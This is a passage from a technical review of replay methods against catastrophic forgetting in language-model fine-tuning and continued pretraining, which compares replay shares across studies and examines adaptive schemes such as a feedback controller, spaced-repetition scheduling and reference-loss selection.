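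The small replay percentages used in work on sequential tasks go back at least to Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*. They took T0, a model already fine-tuned on 50 datasets at once, and taught it eight new tasks in a row, such as simplifying text, writing haiku and writing tweets in the style of a given celebrity. Without replay, T0 catastrophically forgot its earlier abilities. When they kept 1% of the data from each earlier task, the 11-billion-parameter version finished with 99.8% of the scores it could reach by training on each task separately, and the 3-billion version with 98.0%. In tests with one new task at a time, even 0.25% kept performance almost stable.

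However, that 1% is the share kept from each earlier task. Scialom and colleagues used 100,000 training examples per task, so they kept 1,000 from each. With 50 earlier tasks, they mixed 50,000 old examples with 100,000 new ones, so a third of the training examples were replay. When they kept only 0.25%, replay still made up about 11%. The result is good, but it comes from a replay share 10 to 30 times the 1% that Bethune and colleagues recommend.

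The larger model also kept nearly all its accuracy on 12 datasets that Scialom and colleagues never replayed, going from 65.6% to 64.4%. They credit pretraining for the resistance to forgetting, because a much smaller pretrained model also kept most of its scores, while a randomly initialized model couldn't learn the tasks properly.

Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025), in *When Less is More*, report strong results with a store ten times smaller still. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on eight sets of language-understanding questions, then on GSM8K math problems, then on code. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and compared three levels of numerical precision for the original weights. After the math stage, accuracy on the language questions was 65% with a store holding 0.1% of the earlier data, compared with 45% without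 replay.

To turn that store size into a replay share, one needs to know how much data there was. The eight question sets come from *LLM-Adapters* (2023), and according to *A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation* (2026) they have 170,420 training examples between them. A 0.1% store is therefore about 170 examples, of which only nine would come from the yes/no questions of BoolQ. Zhang and colleagues go through GSM8K's 7,500 or so training problems once. If each stored example also comes up once, the shares during the math stage are:

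| Store, as % of earlier data | Stored examples | Replay share (of examples) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 170 | 2% |
| 1% | 1,700 | 19% |
| 5% | 8,500 | 53% |
| 20% | 34,000 | 82% |

The 0.1% store corresponds to a replay share of about 2%, roughly the share Bethune and colleagues found useful. Zhang and colleagues recommend a store of 1 to 2% for language understanding, which would make up 19 to 31% of the examples in the math stage. With a 20% store, replay makes up most of the training. This additional language training probably explains why the full-precision model scored 77.9% on the language questions at that setting, above the 74.4% it had reached just after learning them.

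Zhang and colleagues' other conclusions are less secure. In the abstract, they write that the lower-precision models need less replay than the full-precision one, but in the conclusion they write that full precision needs only minimal replay and that heavily compressed models are very sensitive to the size of the replay store. They ran each setting once, so some of the differences between precision levels may be due to chance. The 20-point gain from 170 examples is probably too large to be chance, particularly as they found it at all three levels.

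The loss of about 30 points without replay also shows that a large model can forget a lot. The Apple formula predicts little forgetting at 1.27 billion parameters, but it concerns web text that the model learned from 100 billion tokens. Llama had learned to answer these questions in a single pass over 170,000 examples, and a skill learned so recently may be much easier to overwrite.

Larger replay stores don't always help. *CL²GEC* (2025) tested stores of 2, 5 and 10% on models that learned to correct Chinese grammar in one academic discipline after another. On most measures, 2 or 5% gave the best result. Qwen still forgot earlier disciplines at every store size, whereas Llama 3 forgot steadily less as the store grew. The paper suggests that too much replay distracts the model from the current discipline. If the whole store is replayed at each stage, a larger store also means a larger share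 of replay in training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of store size from that of replay share.

Setting replay's share of each batch separately from the number of stored texts avoids confusing the two. *GeRe* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reserves a set proportion of every batch for replay and fills it from a fixed collection of about 1,000 general texts, which it reuses through the whole sequence of tasks. The collection doesn't need to be resized when a new task has more or less data, and every batch includes some replayed text.

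### When the loss hides the damage

Bethune and colleagues measure forgetting by loss. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, and note that the task accuracy of small models is noisy and close to chance. But for models that people use as assistants, a measure based on probabilities, such as loss, can miss most of the damage.

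In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three assistant models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs about recent biomedical articles, and separately on 9,600 about energy and engineering. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require written answers, but by 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored by the probabilities the model gave to the options. The models had learned to answer in a sentence, like their training examples, and their typical response to a test of instruction-following shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter in all lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model replied with a single sentence that began with a capital.

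MMLU isn't the same as loss on pretraining text, so this doesn't refute the 1% rule. But steady loss on pretraining text doesn't show that a fine-tuned assistant still works. The choice of test text matters for base models too. When *In-Cell Learning* drew its 10% replay from Wikipedia, perplexity ended at 11.9 on Wikipedia and 46 on passages from novels. With replay from the more varied Pile, it ended at 13.6 on Wikipedia and 35 on novels. A test on Wikipedia alone would have favored Wikipedia replay, despite its worse result on novels.

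Shi and colleagues reduced the average decline across all five benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4 by replaying general instructions with answers written by the original model. They used one replayed sequence for every new one, so replay made up 50% of the sequences. It made up roughly 92% of the answer tokens, because the replayed answers averaged about 340 tokens and the new ones about 30. But they averaged the loss within each sequence and gave the replay loss a weight of 0.25, so replay received only 20% of the total loss weight. Comparing their ratio with Bethune and colleagues' 1% therefore requires choosing one of these three measures.

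## How much replay does a long run on a new corpus need?

A replay share of 5% prevents most of the forgetting when the new corpus resembles the old one, and about 25% does the same when the new corpus is in another language. These figures come from runs on hundreds of billions of new tokens, where even a 1% share removed more than half of the forgetting. Recommendations of 50% or more mostly come from experiments that use a stricter standard for forgetting or add new text in many small stages.

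### What each extra bit of replay buys

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested the widest range of shares. They pretrained a model with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, which is mostly English. Then they continued on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a later English collection with many of the same sources, or on 200 billion tokens of German web text. The loss on the Pile was 2.17 after pretraining. The table shows how far it had risen by the end of the second stage, next to the final loss on the new corpus:

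| Replay share | Rise in Pile loss after SlimPajama | SlimPajama loss | Rise in Pile loss after German | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 2.50 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 2.50 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 2.51 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 2.51 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | – | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| 50% | −0.01 | 2.54 | 0.07 | 1.22 |
| Both corpora together, from scratch | 0.00 | 2.53 | 0.09 | 1.25 |

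The first 1% of replay reduces forgetting more than any later increase. It removes two-thirds of the forgetting after SlimPajama and about half after German. But the German run causes so much forgetting that, even with 1% replay, it nearly doubles the model's perplexity on the Pile. With 25% replay, it raises perplexity by 17%.

Ibrahim and colleagues kept the total number of training tokens fixed, so every replayed token displaced a new one. At 50% replay, the model trained on 100 billion tokens of German instead of 200 billion. They chose 5% replay for SlimPajama and 25% for German because those shares roughly matched the average loss of retraining from scratch and left more room for new text. They replayed the Pile in its original order, since shuffling it had made no noticeable difference in early tests.

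In a model with 9.6 billion parameters, 5% replay reduced the rise in Pile loss after training on SlimPajama from 0.23 to 0.04. The loss on SlimPajama was 2.00 with or without replay. This fits the view of Marek and colleagues that a model with enough capacity should be able to learn new data without changing its predictions on old data.

### Replay or a larger model

Replay uses compute that a developer could instead put into a larger model. Abbes and colleagues compared the two options by training Llama-type models of 99 million, 560 million, 1.1 billion and 5.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German, in that order and in a single pass. They used replay shares of 0, 25 and 50%. They added replay on top of all the new text, so a higher share meant a longer run that used more compute.

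A background process loaded old text from their on-disk store into memory ahead of time so that the GPUs didn't have to wait. (If the store ever filled up, their program would write every new sequence over a random old one, so the oldest languages would gradually fade from it.)

For the 560-million-parameter model, the final loss on validation text from all three languages was about 3.3 without replay and about 3.0 with 50% replay (perplexities of 27 and 20), with the 25% run in between. Abbes and colleagues also tabulate the final loss on each language, which averages 2.90 without replay, 2.40 with 25% and 2.29 with 50%. Both sets of results show a lower loss with replay, but the size of the reduction differs, and no weighting of the three languages turns the tabulated losses into 3.3 and 3.0.

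In the next table, which uses the tabulated losses, retained loss is the average loss over the three languages at the end of training. Mean forgetting is the average rise in loss on English and French from the end of each language's own stage to the end of training, and is calculated here from the same tables.

| Parameters | Retained loss at 0 / 25 / 50% replay | Mean forgetting at 0 / 25 / 50% replay |
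|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 3.23 / 2.86 / 2.65 | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.33 |
| 560 million | 2.90 / 2.40 / 2.29 | 0.55 / 0.37 / 0.35 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.50 / 2.29 / 2.08 | 0.45 / 0.23 / 0.13 |
| 5.7 billion | 1.47 / 1.08 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.13 / 0.15 |

In the three smaller models, replay clearly reduced forgetting. The largest model forgot as much with 50% replay as without any, and its retained loss was lower with replay only because it had learned each language better to begin with. Even for English, which came first, its loss at the end of the stage was 1.90 without replay and 1.10 with 50% replay.

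This is odd, because at that point there was no earlier language to replay. One possible reason is that the pseudocode adds each sequence to the store as it arrives. The model may therefore have replayed English during the English stage, in effect making a second pass over the same text. But a second pass would normally lower the loss by less than 0.1. Either something else differed between the runs or the tables contain mistakes, so the results for the largest model are weak evidence about forgetting.

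#### The comparison at equal compute

Using 50% replay doubles the compute per new token, so the 560-million-parameter model with that share takes about as much compute to train as the 1.1-billion-parameter model without replay. The smaller model had a retained loss of 2.29, against 2.50 for the larger one. On the plotted curves the two finished close together. Even a tie would favor replay, because the smaller model takes about half as much compute to run after training.

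Raising the replay share from 25% to 50% multiplies the compute by 1.5. Abbes and colleagues fitted curves of loss against compute and concluded that 25% replay is a better use of compute than a larger model, but that for large models, going from 25% to 50% is not. Interpolating between the model sizes in their tables supports this for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. Its retained loss was 2.08 with 50% replay, while a model 1.5 times as large with 25% replay would be at about 1.99. For the 560-million-parameter model, 50% replay was slightly better than the same increase in size (2.29 against about 2.33).

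The conclusion about 50% depends on how much a larger model helps, and here it helped a lot. At 25% replay, going from 1.1 to 5.7 billion parameters lowered the retained loss from 2.29 to 1.08. In the experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues, a model 24 times as large lowered the loss on the Pile only from 2.17 to 1.75. Going from 25% to 50% replay lowered the loss by 0.11 to 0.21 in the four models of Abbes and colleagues. At the rate Ibrahim and colleagues found, 1.5 times as many parameters would lower it by only about 0.05, so more replay would be the better use of compute. The comparison by Abbes and colleagues also leaves out the extra compute a larger model needs every time someone uses it.

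Scores on English multiple-choice tests also favor a 25% replay share. The 5.7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.3% on HellaSwag, PIQA and PubMedQA without replay, 75.6% with a 25% share and 72.9% with 50%. A model trained on all three languages together averaged 76.0%. The drop at 50% comes entirely from PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, and may well be noise.

The experiment with five languages used only the 1.1-billion-parameter model. Most methods forgot more as Arabic and Japanese joined the sequence, and training without replay got much worse. The runs with 50% replay performed well, especially with an extra step called Reptile.

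### The Reptile step

Every 500 batches, Abbes and colleagues moved the model most of the way back to where it had been 500 batches earlier. In their notation, with θ for the weights,

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \theta_{t-500} + 0.1\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-500})$$

A weight that had gone from 2.0 to 3.0 over those 500 batches would restart from 2.1. Training would then continue normally from there for the next 500 batches.

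This sounds like a way of throwing away 90% of the progress. The justification is a result by Nichol and colleagues, who introduced Reptile in 2018. For a small learning rate β, repeated steps of this kind approximately minimize

$$2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl[L(B_i) - \sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\beta\,\nabla L(B_i)\cdot\nabla L(B_j)\Bigr]$$

where B₁ to B_k are the k batches between two Reptile steps. The first part is the ordinary loss. The second part rewards transfer between batches, meaning that their gradients point in similar directions. Because replay puts old text into every batch, this should favor changes that help old and new text at once. The method is a cheaper version of the meta-experience replay of Riemer and colleagues, which takes such a step after every new example. At one step per 500 batches, the extra arithmetic is negligible.

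The table shows how much Reptile lowered the retained loss:

| Parameters | Without replay | With 25% replay | With 50% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 560 million | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 5.7 billion | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

(The 0.39 uses the average of the three languages' losses, 1.90. The paper prints that average as 2.24, which would make the gain 0.05.)

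The largest model ended at 0.91 with Reptile and 25% replay, better than the 0.97 it reached with 50% replay and no Reptile. In the three smaller models, doubling the replay helped more than adding Reptile. The largest model with 50% replay and Reptile had the best result on the English tests, 77.1%, about a point above joint training.

It is less clear that Reptile works by reducing forgetting. Abbes and colleagues report that 50% replay with Reptile gives the lowest forgetting at every model size, but their loss tables don't support this. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model with 50% replay, adding Reptile raises mean forgetting from 0.13 to 0.30. The tables mostly show that loss is lower with Reptile from the first stage onward.

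Keeping only a tenth of each movement also makes the model change more slowly, as a lower learning rate would, and smooths out noise from individual batches. The formula above holds for small learning rates and may not describe 500 steps with AdamW well. A run with the same replay and a lower learning rate would show whether aligned gradients contribute to the gain.

### How much new text a model can take

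In *CMR Scaling Law*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) look for the largest share of new text that a training mix can contain without lasting harm to the model's general ability. They call this share the critical mixture ratio, and the rest of the mix is replay.

They pretrained models of 460 million to 3.1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. Then they trained each one on 20 billion more tokens, a mixture of general text and financial documents. The loss on financial text fell throughout. The loss on general text usually rose at first and then came down again. A mixture counts as feasible if it meets two conditions:

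- At the end of the run, the loss on general text is at most 0.05 above its starting value.
- Before the run ends, the loss on general text has stopped rising and started to fall.

The critical mixture ratio is the largest feasible share of new text. To avoid training a model at every possible share, Gu and colleagues fitted curves to the runs they had, with new text making up an eighth, a quarter, a third or a half of the mixture. For each share, the curve for general loss gives the point where it turns downward. If that point comes before the end of the run, the share is feasible. Repeating this for runs of different lengths gives a formula for the critical ratio:

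$$R_{\text{CMR}} = \alpha_4\,T^{s_4} + \beta_3$$

Here T is the length of the run, and α₄, s₄ and β₃ are constants fitted separately for each model size and each domain. The formula can therefore extrapolate to longer runs but not to larger models. At 20 billion tokens it gives these shares for financial text:

| Parameters | Largest share of new text | Replay share |
|---|---|---|
| 460 million | 29.8% | 70.2% |
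| 940 million | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 41.4% | 58.6% |
| 3.1 billion | 47.8% | 52.2% |

Larger models can take more new text, and so can models that train for longer. Gu and colleagues expect the critical ratio to approach 100% as the run gets longer without limit. This seems to contradict the idea that a longer run causes more forgetting. But a long run with a fixed share of replay also contains a lot of old text. At 70% replay, 20 billion tokens include 14 billion tokens of further general training, which eventually brings the loss on general text back down. (They plot the formula up to T = 250 and equate this with 500 billion tokens, but on their own scale, where T = 100 is 20 billion, it would be 50 billion.)

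The second condition is hard to meet in a short run. A model whose general loss has risen by only 0.03 still fails if the loss is not yet falling. The critical ratio is therefore useful for developers who want no lasting decline, but it overstates the replay that others need.

Even so, Fu, Khasanova and colleagues (2025) cite it in *DACP* as their reason for mixing old and new text half and half. They continued pretraining Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on 25 billion tokens of business phone transcripts and 25 billion tokens of educational web text. After fine-tuning on instructions, both models wrote better summaries than versions that had skipped the continued pretraining. On a test of listing the tasks agreed in a call, Mistral's ROUGE-1 score rose from 54.0 to 57.4 and Llama's from 56.3 to 56.8.

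Fu and colleagues tried totals of 1, 5 and 50 billion tokens, always at a one-to-one ratio, and larger totals generally did better. They tested the models only on summarizing conversations and didn't measure forgetting, so the results show that a half-and-half mixture can work, but not whether 10% replay would have been enough.

At the high end of the range, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, continued training almost entirely on old sources. They wanted to improve the general abilities of a 15-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and the only new material was 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers. After 300 billion more tokens, the model's average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense, programming and multilingual mathematics rose from 48.9% to 51.5% with only the old mixture, and to 53.4% with 10% questions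 and answers throughout. It reached 54.3% when they saved the questions and answers for the last 50 billion tokens, so that old sources supplied about 98% of the run.

Further tuning of the mixture and learning rate raised the score to 56.1%. Parmar and colleagues used old text as the main training material, not as a safeguard against forgetting, and never measured the loss on it. Their result therefore shouldn't count as evidence that preventing forgetting takes 98% replay.

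### Text that arrives every month

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated repeatedly updating a model to keep it current, using 114 monthly collections of Common Crawl web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it in 113 monthly stages with 330 billion tokens in all, or about 2.9 billion per stage.

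The experiments used two main replay rules. One gave half of each stage to the new month and divided the other half equally among all earlier months. The other gave every month seen so far an equal share, so the replay share grew from 50% in the second month to 99% in the last. The total per stage was fixed, so replay displaced new text, and under the equal-share rule the last month got only about 26 million tokens.

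Li and colleagues measured regret, which is the model's loss on a month's text minus that of a reference model trained from scratch on all the months. The table gives the average regret on months before the latest one and on the latest month itself:

| Method | Earlier months | Latest month |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| 50% replay | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 |
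| 50% replay with a falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Half replay removes nearly all the regret on earlier months but slightly worsens performance on the latest one. The equal-share rule does slightly better than half replay on the earlier months and much worse on the latest one. Li and colleagues also tried EWC, which discourages changes to weights that matter for old text, but it reduced the regret on earlier months only to 0.055.

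When the peak learning rate declined from stage to stage, the 50% rule did as well as periodic retraining when tested on earlier months and better on the latest month. It used 440 billion training tokens, while the seven retrained models needed 1.16 trillion, 2.6 times as many. These results don't show whether 10% or 25% would have been nearly as good, though the appendix to *TiC-LM* covers other fixed shares.

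In the final stage, half of 2.9 billion tokens is spread over 113 earlier months, or about 13 million tokens per month. This small sample is enough, which suggests that the months have a lot in common, so replaying one also helps the model retain the months near it.

Li and colleagues found that replay hurt in some domains. On answers from Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, average regret on past months rose from 0.017 without replay to 0.027 with 50% replay and 0.039 with equal shares. On PyTorch documentation, regret rose from −0.020 to 0.020 and 0.106. PyTorch first appeared in 2016, so replaying pages from 2013 to 2015 only used up tokens. Replay did help on mathematics questions and on documentation for NumPy, an older library, because early web pages already covered them well.

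### Why the recommendations run from 1% to 50%

The table puts the experiments in common units. "New text" is the number of tokens from the new corpus in one stage, before replay displaces any of them. The loss figures are increases in loss on old text, except for Li and colleagues' figures, which are regret against the reference model.

| Study | New text per stage | Replay shares tried | What replay does to new text | Loss on old text, without and with replay | Share favored |
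|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues, fine-tuning on arXiv, 1.27 billion parameters | up to 0.03 billion | 0–5% | nothing lost | 0.11; 0.07 at 1% | about 1% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, SlimPajama | 300 billion | 0–50% | displaces it | 0.27; 0.06 at 5% | 5% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, German | 200 billion | 0–50% | displaces it | 1.39; 0.16 at 25% | 25% |
| Abbes and colleagues, loss on English, 560 million parameters | 100 billion | 0, 25, 50% | comes on top | 0.90; 0.63 at 25%; 0.57 at 50% | 25% for large models |
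| Gu and colleagues, finance, 3.1 billion parameters | 20 billion | 50–87.5% | displaces it | limit of 0.05 | 52% |
| Li and colleagues | 2.9 billion | 0, 50%, 50% rising to 99% | displaces it | 0.082; 0.007 at 50% | 50% |
| Fu and colleagues | 25 billion | 50% | comes on top | not measured | 50% |
| Parmar and colleagues | about 5 billion | 90–100% | not applicable | not measured | about 98% |

**Distance between domains** best explains how much replay a run needs. With the same model and method, Ibrahim and colleagues found that German caused five times as much forgetting as SlimPajama. Under Gu and colleagues' limit of 0.05 on forgetting, Ibrahim's 405-million-parameter model needs about 10% replay for SlimPajama, and even 50% is not enough for German. Gu and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. Their 460-million-parameter model could be trained on up to 36.7% new text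 when that text was academic papers, which made up about 10% of its pretraining data, and up to 29.8% when it was financial documents, which were rarer there.

A longer run may not need a larger share of replay. One of Bethune and colleagues' fine-tuning runs reached its best point after about 1,800 steps, while the SlimPajama runs lasted about 132,000. More steps give the model more chance to drift, but a fixed share also supplies more old text as the run goes on. One percent of 300 billion tokens is 3 billion, a large and varied sample.

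**A lower learning rate** can replace some of the replay. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a constant low rate led to the least forgetting, but the model learned the new corpus poorly, so they raised the rate back to its pretraining peak at the start of the second stage. Li and colleagues found that the best peak for their monthly updates was 30 times lower than in the initial pretraining, which they attributed to their stages being smaller and more frequent. Parmar and colleagues started from the rate at which pretraining had ended, and every attempt to raise it first made the scores worse, as one might expect when nearly all the text is familiar. Wang et al. (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, derive a formula for the loss that includes the learning rate, the number of steps and the distance between the corpora. It is hard to apply a replay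 share to another run without knowing these three.

The effect of a high replay share depends on whether replay displaces new text. If the total amount of training text is fixed, 50% replay halves the new text, so the model learns less of it. If replay is added on top, the model sees all the new text, but a 50% share doubles the compute. The extra training may also improve the model in ways unrelated to forgetting, which makes high shares look better. A company with a small corpus and spare GPUs should add replay on top, while one with more new text than it has the compute to train on has to give up some new text to make room for replay.

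**The measure of forgetting** can determine whether replay seems necessary. Training on SlimPajama without replay raised the loss on the Pile by 0.27, but the average score on English tests also rose slightly, from 34.0% to 34.9%. By that measure, no replay was necessary. After training on German without replay, the score fell from 34.0% to 29.2%. With 25% replay it was 32.5%, the same as training on both corpora from scratch.

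The two kinds of measure can also differ in the other direction. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) found that including English while adapting a model to another language made no difference to validation perplexity, but was critical for the model's ability to do tasks in the new language. Without English, the model forgot early in training how to learn from examples in its prompt, though this affected its accuracy only later.

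Ibrahim and colleagues recommend testing several replay shares on a limited number of tokens, with evaluations that suit the intended use, because differences between shares appear very early in training. This approach still fixes one share for the whole run. *Replay on Demand* (2026) compares fixed shares with a method that needs no preset share.

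## Should the amount and choice of replay change during training?

The amount and choice of replay should probably change during training, but the gain looks small. In the most careful comparison so far, a method that raises the replay share as forgetting appears did slightly better than fixed shares of about the same size, but it used nearly three times the compute of an ordinary run. A developer with that much compute could instead try three fixed shares and keep the best.

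There are good reasons to expect some gain from changing replay during training. Early replay has almost nothing to correct because the model has barely begun to forget. Later, the loss rises more on some kinds of old text than on others. A fixed share uses as many tokens on old text at the start as at the end, and as many on text the model still predicts well as on text it is forgetting. To do better, the training program has to measure forgetting during training, and methods differ mainly in what they measure and in how much detail.

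### A controller that reacts to forgetting

Every 240 training steps, the program computes the loss on five batches from each domain seen so far, drawn from a small sample of training text that it keeps for this purpose. For each earlier domain, it calculates the rise in loss since the end of that domain's stage, which is also how TRC² scores forgetting. It then averages these rises to get f̄.

It divides this average by the logarithm of a reference perplexity P, so that the same rise counts for less when losses are high anyway. Then it blends the result with earlier readings to smooth out noise:

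$$g = \frac{\bar f}{\max(1,\, |\ln P|)} \qquad\qquad \tilde g \leftarrow 0.3\,\tilde g + 0.7\,g$$

The controller tolerates a gap of 0.001. Anything above that is the error e, and I is the running total of the errors, up to a maximum:

$$e = \max(0,\; \tilde g - 0.001) \qquad\qquad I \leftarrow \min(I_{\max},\; I + e)$$

These two numbers set the loss weight w of replay, the number of old chunks d per batch, and the fraction ρ of those chunks that come from the reservoir:

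$$w = 0.05 + e + 0.05\,I \qquad d = \text{round}\bigl(4(1 + k e)\bigr) \qquad \rho = 0.5 + 4e$$

Here k is a constant, and the program keeps w between 0 and 0.15, d between 2 and 6, and ρ between 0 and 1. This is a proportional–integral controller, the kind used to hold an oven at a set temperature. The e term responds to the current gap, and the I term keeps raising the weight as long as a gap persists.

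Suppose the loss on earlier domains averages 0.15 above its reference and ln P is 3. Then g is 0.05 and, once the smoothing has caught up, e is 0.049. The reservoir's fraction rises from 0.5 to about 0.7, so it supplies three of four old chunks instead of two. The weight goes to about 0.10 at first. If the gap stays the same for ten readings, I reaches 0.49 and the weight is about 0.12.

The controller probably spent most of the actual runs at its limits. In the version of TRC² that Khadangi examined most closely, the loss on C4 averaged 0.63 above its reference over the WikiText-103 stage. With the perplexities in that run, this makes g somewhere between 0.15 and 0.2, which is enough to push both the weight and the reservoir's fraction to their maximum. A rise in loss of about 0.4 would be enough to do this. The settings can't fall below their starting values, since e and I are never negative.

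The controller worked more or less like a switch. During the first stage, when there was no earlier domain to forget, it kept the replay weight at 0.05 and drew half the chunks from the ring buffer. Soon after the domain changed, it raised the weight to 0.15 and drew every chunk from the reservoir. Fixing the second settings in advance might have worked just as well, but Khadangi's ablations remove whole modules and don't test this. The upper limit on replay may also have been too low, because the loss on C4 kept rising long after the controller reached it.

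The measurement takes very little compute, at most 15 batches without weight updates for every 240 training steps. But it is coarse, with only eight readings in the 2,000-step GSM8K stage. The controller also averages over all earlier domains and draws from the reservoir at random, so if the model is forgetting C4 but not WikiText-103, both still get the same amount of extra replay.

### Giving each passage a review date

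Flash-card programs use spaced repetition, in which a card returns after a longer gap each time the learner remembers it and at once if the learner forgets it. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applies the flash-card algorithm SuperMemo-2 to passages of training text, in a method called Spaced Repetition Training.

Every passage, old or new, has a due date (a training step), a current interval I, and an ease factor E that starts at 2.5. The initial due dates all fall within the first few steps. A training step then goes like this:

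1. The program fills up to 20% of the batch with old passages, picked at random from those that are due, and the rest with new passages that are due.
2. It computes the perplexity of each passage from the predictions that training needs anyway, before the weights change.
3. It converts the perplexity into a grade q, from 5 for a perplexity below 50 down to 0 for 5,000 or more.
4. It updates E and the interval, and adds the interval to the current step to get the next due date.

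The update to the ease factor is

$$E \leftarrow \max\bigl(1.3,\; E + 0.1 - (5-q)(0.08 + 0.02(5-q))\bigr)$$

A grade of 5 raises E by 0.1, a 4 leaves it unchanged, and a 3 lowers it by 0.14. A grade below 3 counts as forgotten and resets the interval to one step. Otherwise the interval is one step after the first success, six after the second, and after that the previous interval times E, rounded up. A passage that gets a 5 every time comes back at successive intervals of 1, 6, 17 and 50 steps.

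Atreya and colleagues tested this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The new text was 31,729 passages of sentences that editors had added to or changed in Wikipedia articles, and the old text was the same number of passages from earlier versions. After the update, the model answered 500 multiple-choice questions on the old text and 500 on the new. All three replay methods reserved 20% of each batch for old text:

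| Method | Old questions (%) | New questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3 | 13.1 |
| No replay | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Uniform random replay | 25.2 | 13.6 |
| Highest perplexity first | 27.4 | 38.8 |
| Spaced Repetition Training | 49.0 | 20.2 |

Atreya and colleagues attribute the 24-point lead over uniform replay on old questions to the scheduling, but the run seems too short for that. They trained for one pass over the new text in batches of 512, which comes to about 77 weight updates and 7,900 places for old passages. There were 31,729 old passages, so at least three-quarters of them were never reviewed. A passage's perplexity can only affect its *second* review, and nearly all the old passages had not yet had their first. If each passage took one place in the batch, scheduled replay must have been almost the same as uniform replay, and the difference in accuracy must have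 come mostly from something else.

The scores are also odd because a model that has forgotten everything should still get about 25% by guessing among four options. Scores of 11.7% and 13.1% suggest that the models had some systematic habit, such as preferring a particular answer letter, and that changes in this habit partly affected the results. When Atreya and colleagues varied the share of old text, accuracy on old questions was 23.6% with a 5% share, 49.6% with 20%, 23.4% with 35% and 27.4% with 95%. Training almost entirely on old text should not preserve old knowledge so much worse than a 20% share does. The error bars reflect the choice of questions but not the differences between training runs, so a second run at each setting might give quite different results.

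In a larger model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the gap was smaller. Accuracy on old Wikipedia questions was 50.2% before the update, 43.0% without replay, 46.2% with uniform replay and 51.6% with scheduling. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 38.8% without replay and to 6.8% with uniform replay, but only to 76.7% with scheduling. Atreya and colleagues take this as a warning that uniform replay can damage reasoning more than training without replay does. The result may not hold up, because it rests on one training run per method. Ibrahim and colleagues and Abbes and colleagues also replayed old text without favoring any of it, and they saw no such effect.

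A test that Atreya and colleagues didn't write gives some support for scheduled replay. On TemporalWiki, which measures how well a model predicts facts from Wikipedia, the 3-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 2,112 to 6,209 without replay and to 2,785 with scheduling. But they don't report uniform replay on this test, so it shows only that replay of some kind helped. They also haven't released their code or questions.

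Even in a longer run, where passages would come up several times, perplexity is a doubtful signal for this purpose because it doesn't separate text the model has forgotten from text that was always hard. A table of sports results may have a perplexity in the thousands both before and after the update, so it would be replayed at every opportunity. A passage whose perplexity has risen from 5 to 20, an increase in loss of 1.4, has been substantially forgotten but would still get the top grade. The results also depend heavily on the thresholds. When Atreya and colleagues raised all of them by half, accuracy on questions about old code fell from 24.4% to 4.8%.

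The method is cheap, at least. It took 14.7% more time than training without replay and 3.5% more than uniform replay.

### Letting old and new chunks compete

*Replay on Demand* deals with the problem of hard text by subtracting the loss that a reference model has on the same chunk. The idea comes from work by Mindermann and colleagues in 2022 on choosing training data. For an old chunk, the reference is the model as it was before training on the new text, so the score is exactly the forgetting on that chunk:

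$$s_{\text{old}}(x) = L_{\text{now}}(x) - L_{\text{start}}(x)$$

For a new chunk, the reference is a specialist, a copy of the starting model that has trained on the new corpus alone until it stopped improving. The score estimates how much the model still has to learn from that chunk:

$$s_{\text{new}}(x) = L_{\text{now}}(x) - L_{\text{specialist}}(x)$$

The specialist forgets a lot of old text, but this does no harm because it scores only new text.

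At each step, the program draws twice as many candidate chunks as the batch can hold, about half old and half new. It scores each chunk by its loss under the current model minus a reference loss computed in advance, then trains on the highest-scoring half, so the proportion of old chunks can vary from step to step.

Here is an invented example with a batch of four, for a model partway through training on legal text:

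| Candidate | Loss now | Reference loss | Score | In the batch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New: court ruling | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.8 | yes |
| New: statute | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | yes |
| New: contract | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 | no |
| New: list of case numbers | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 | no |
| Old: French article | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | yes |
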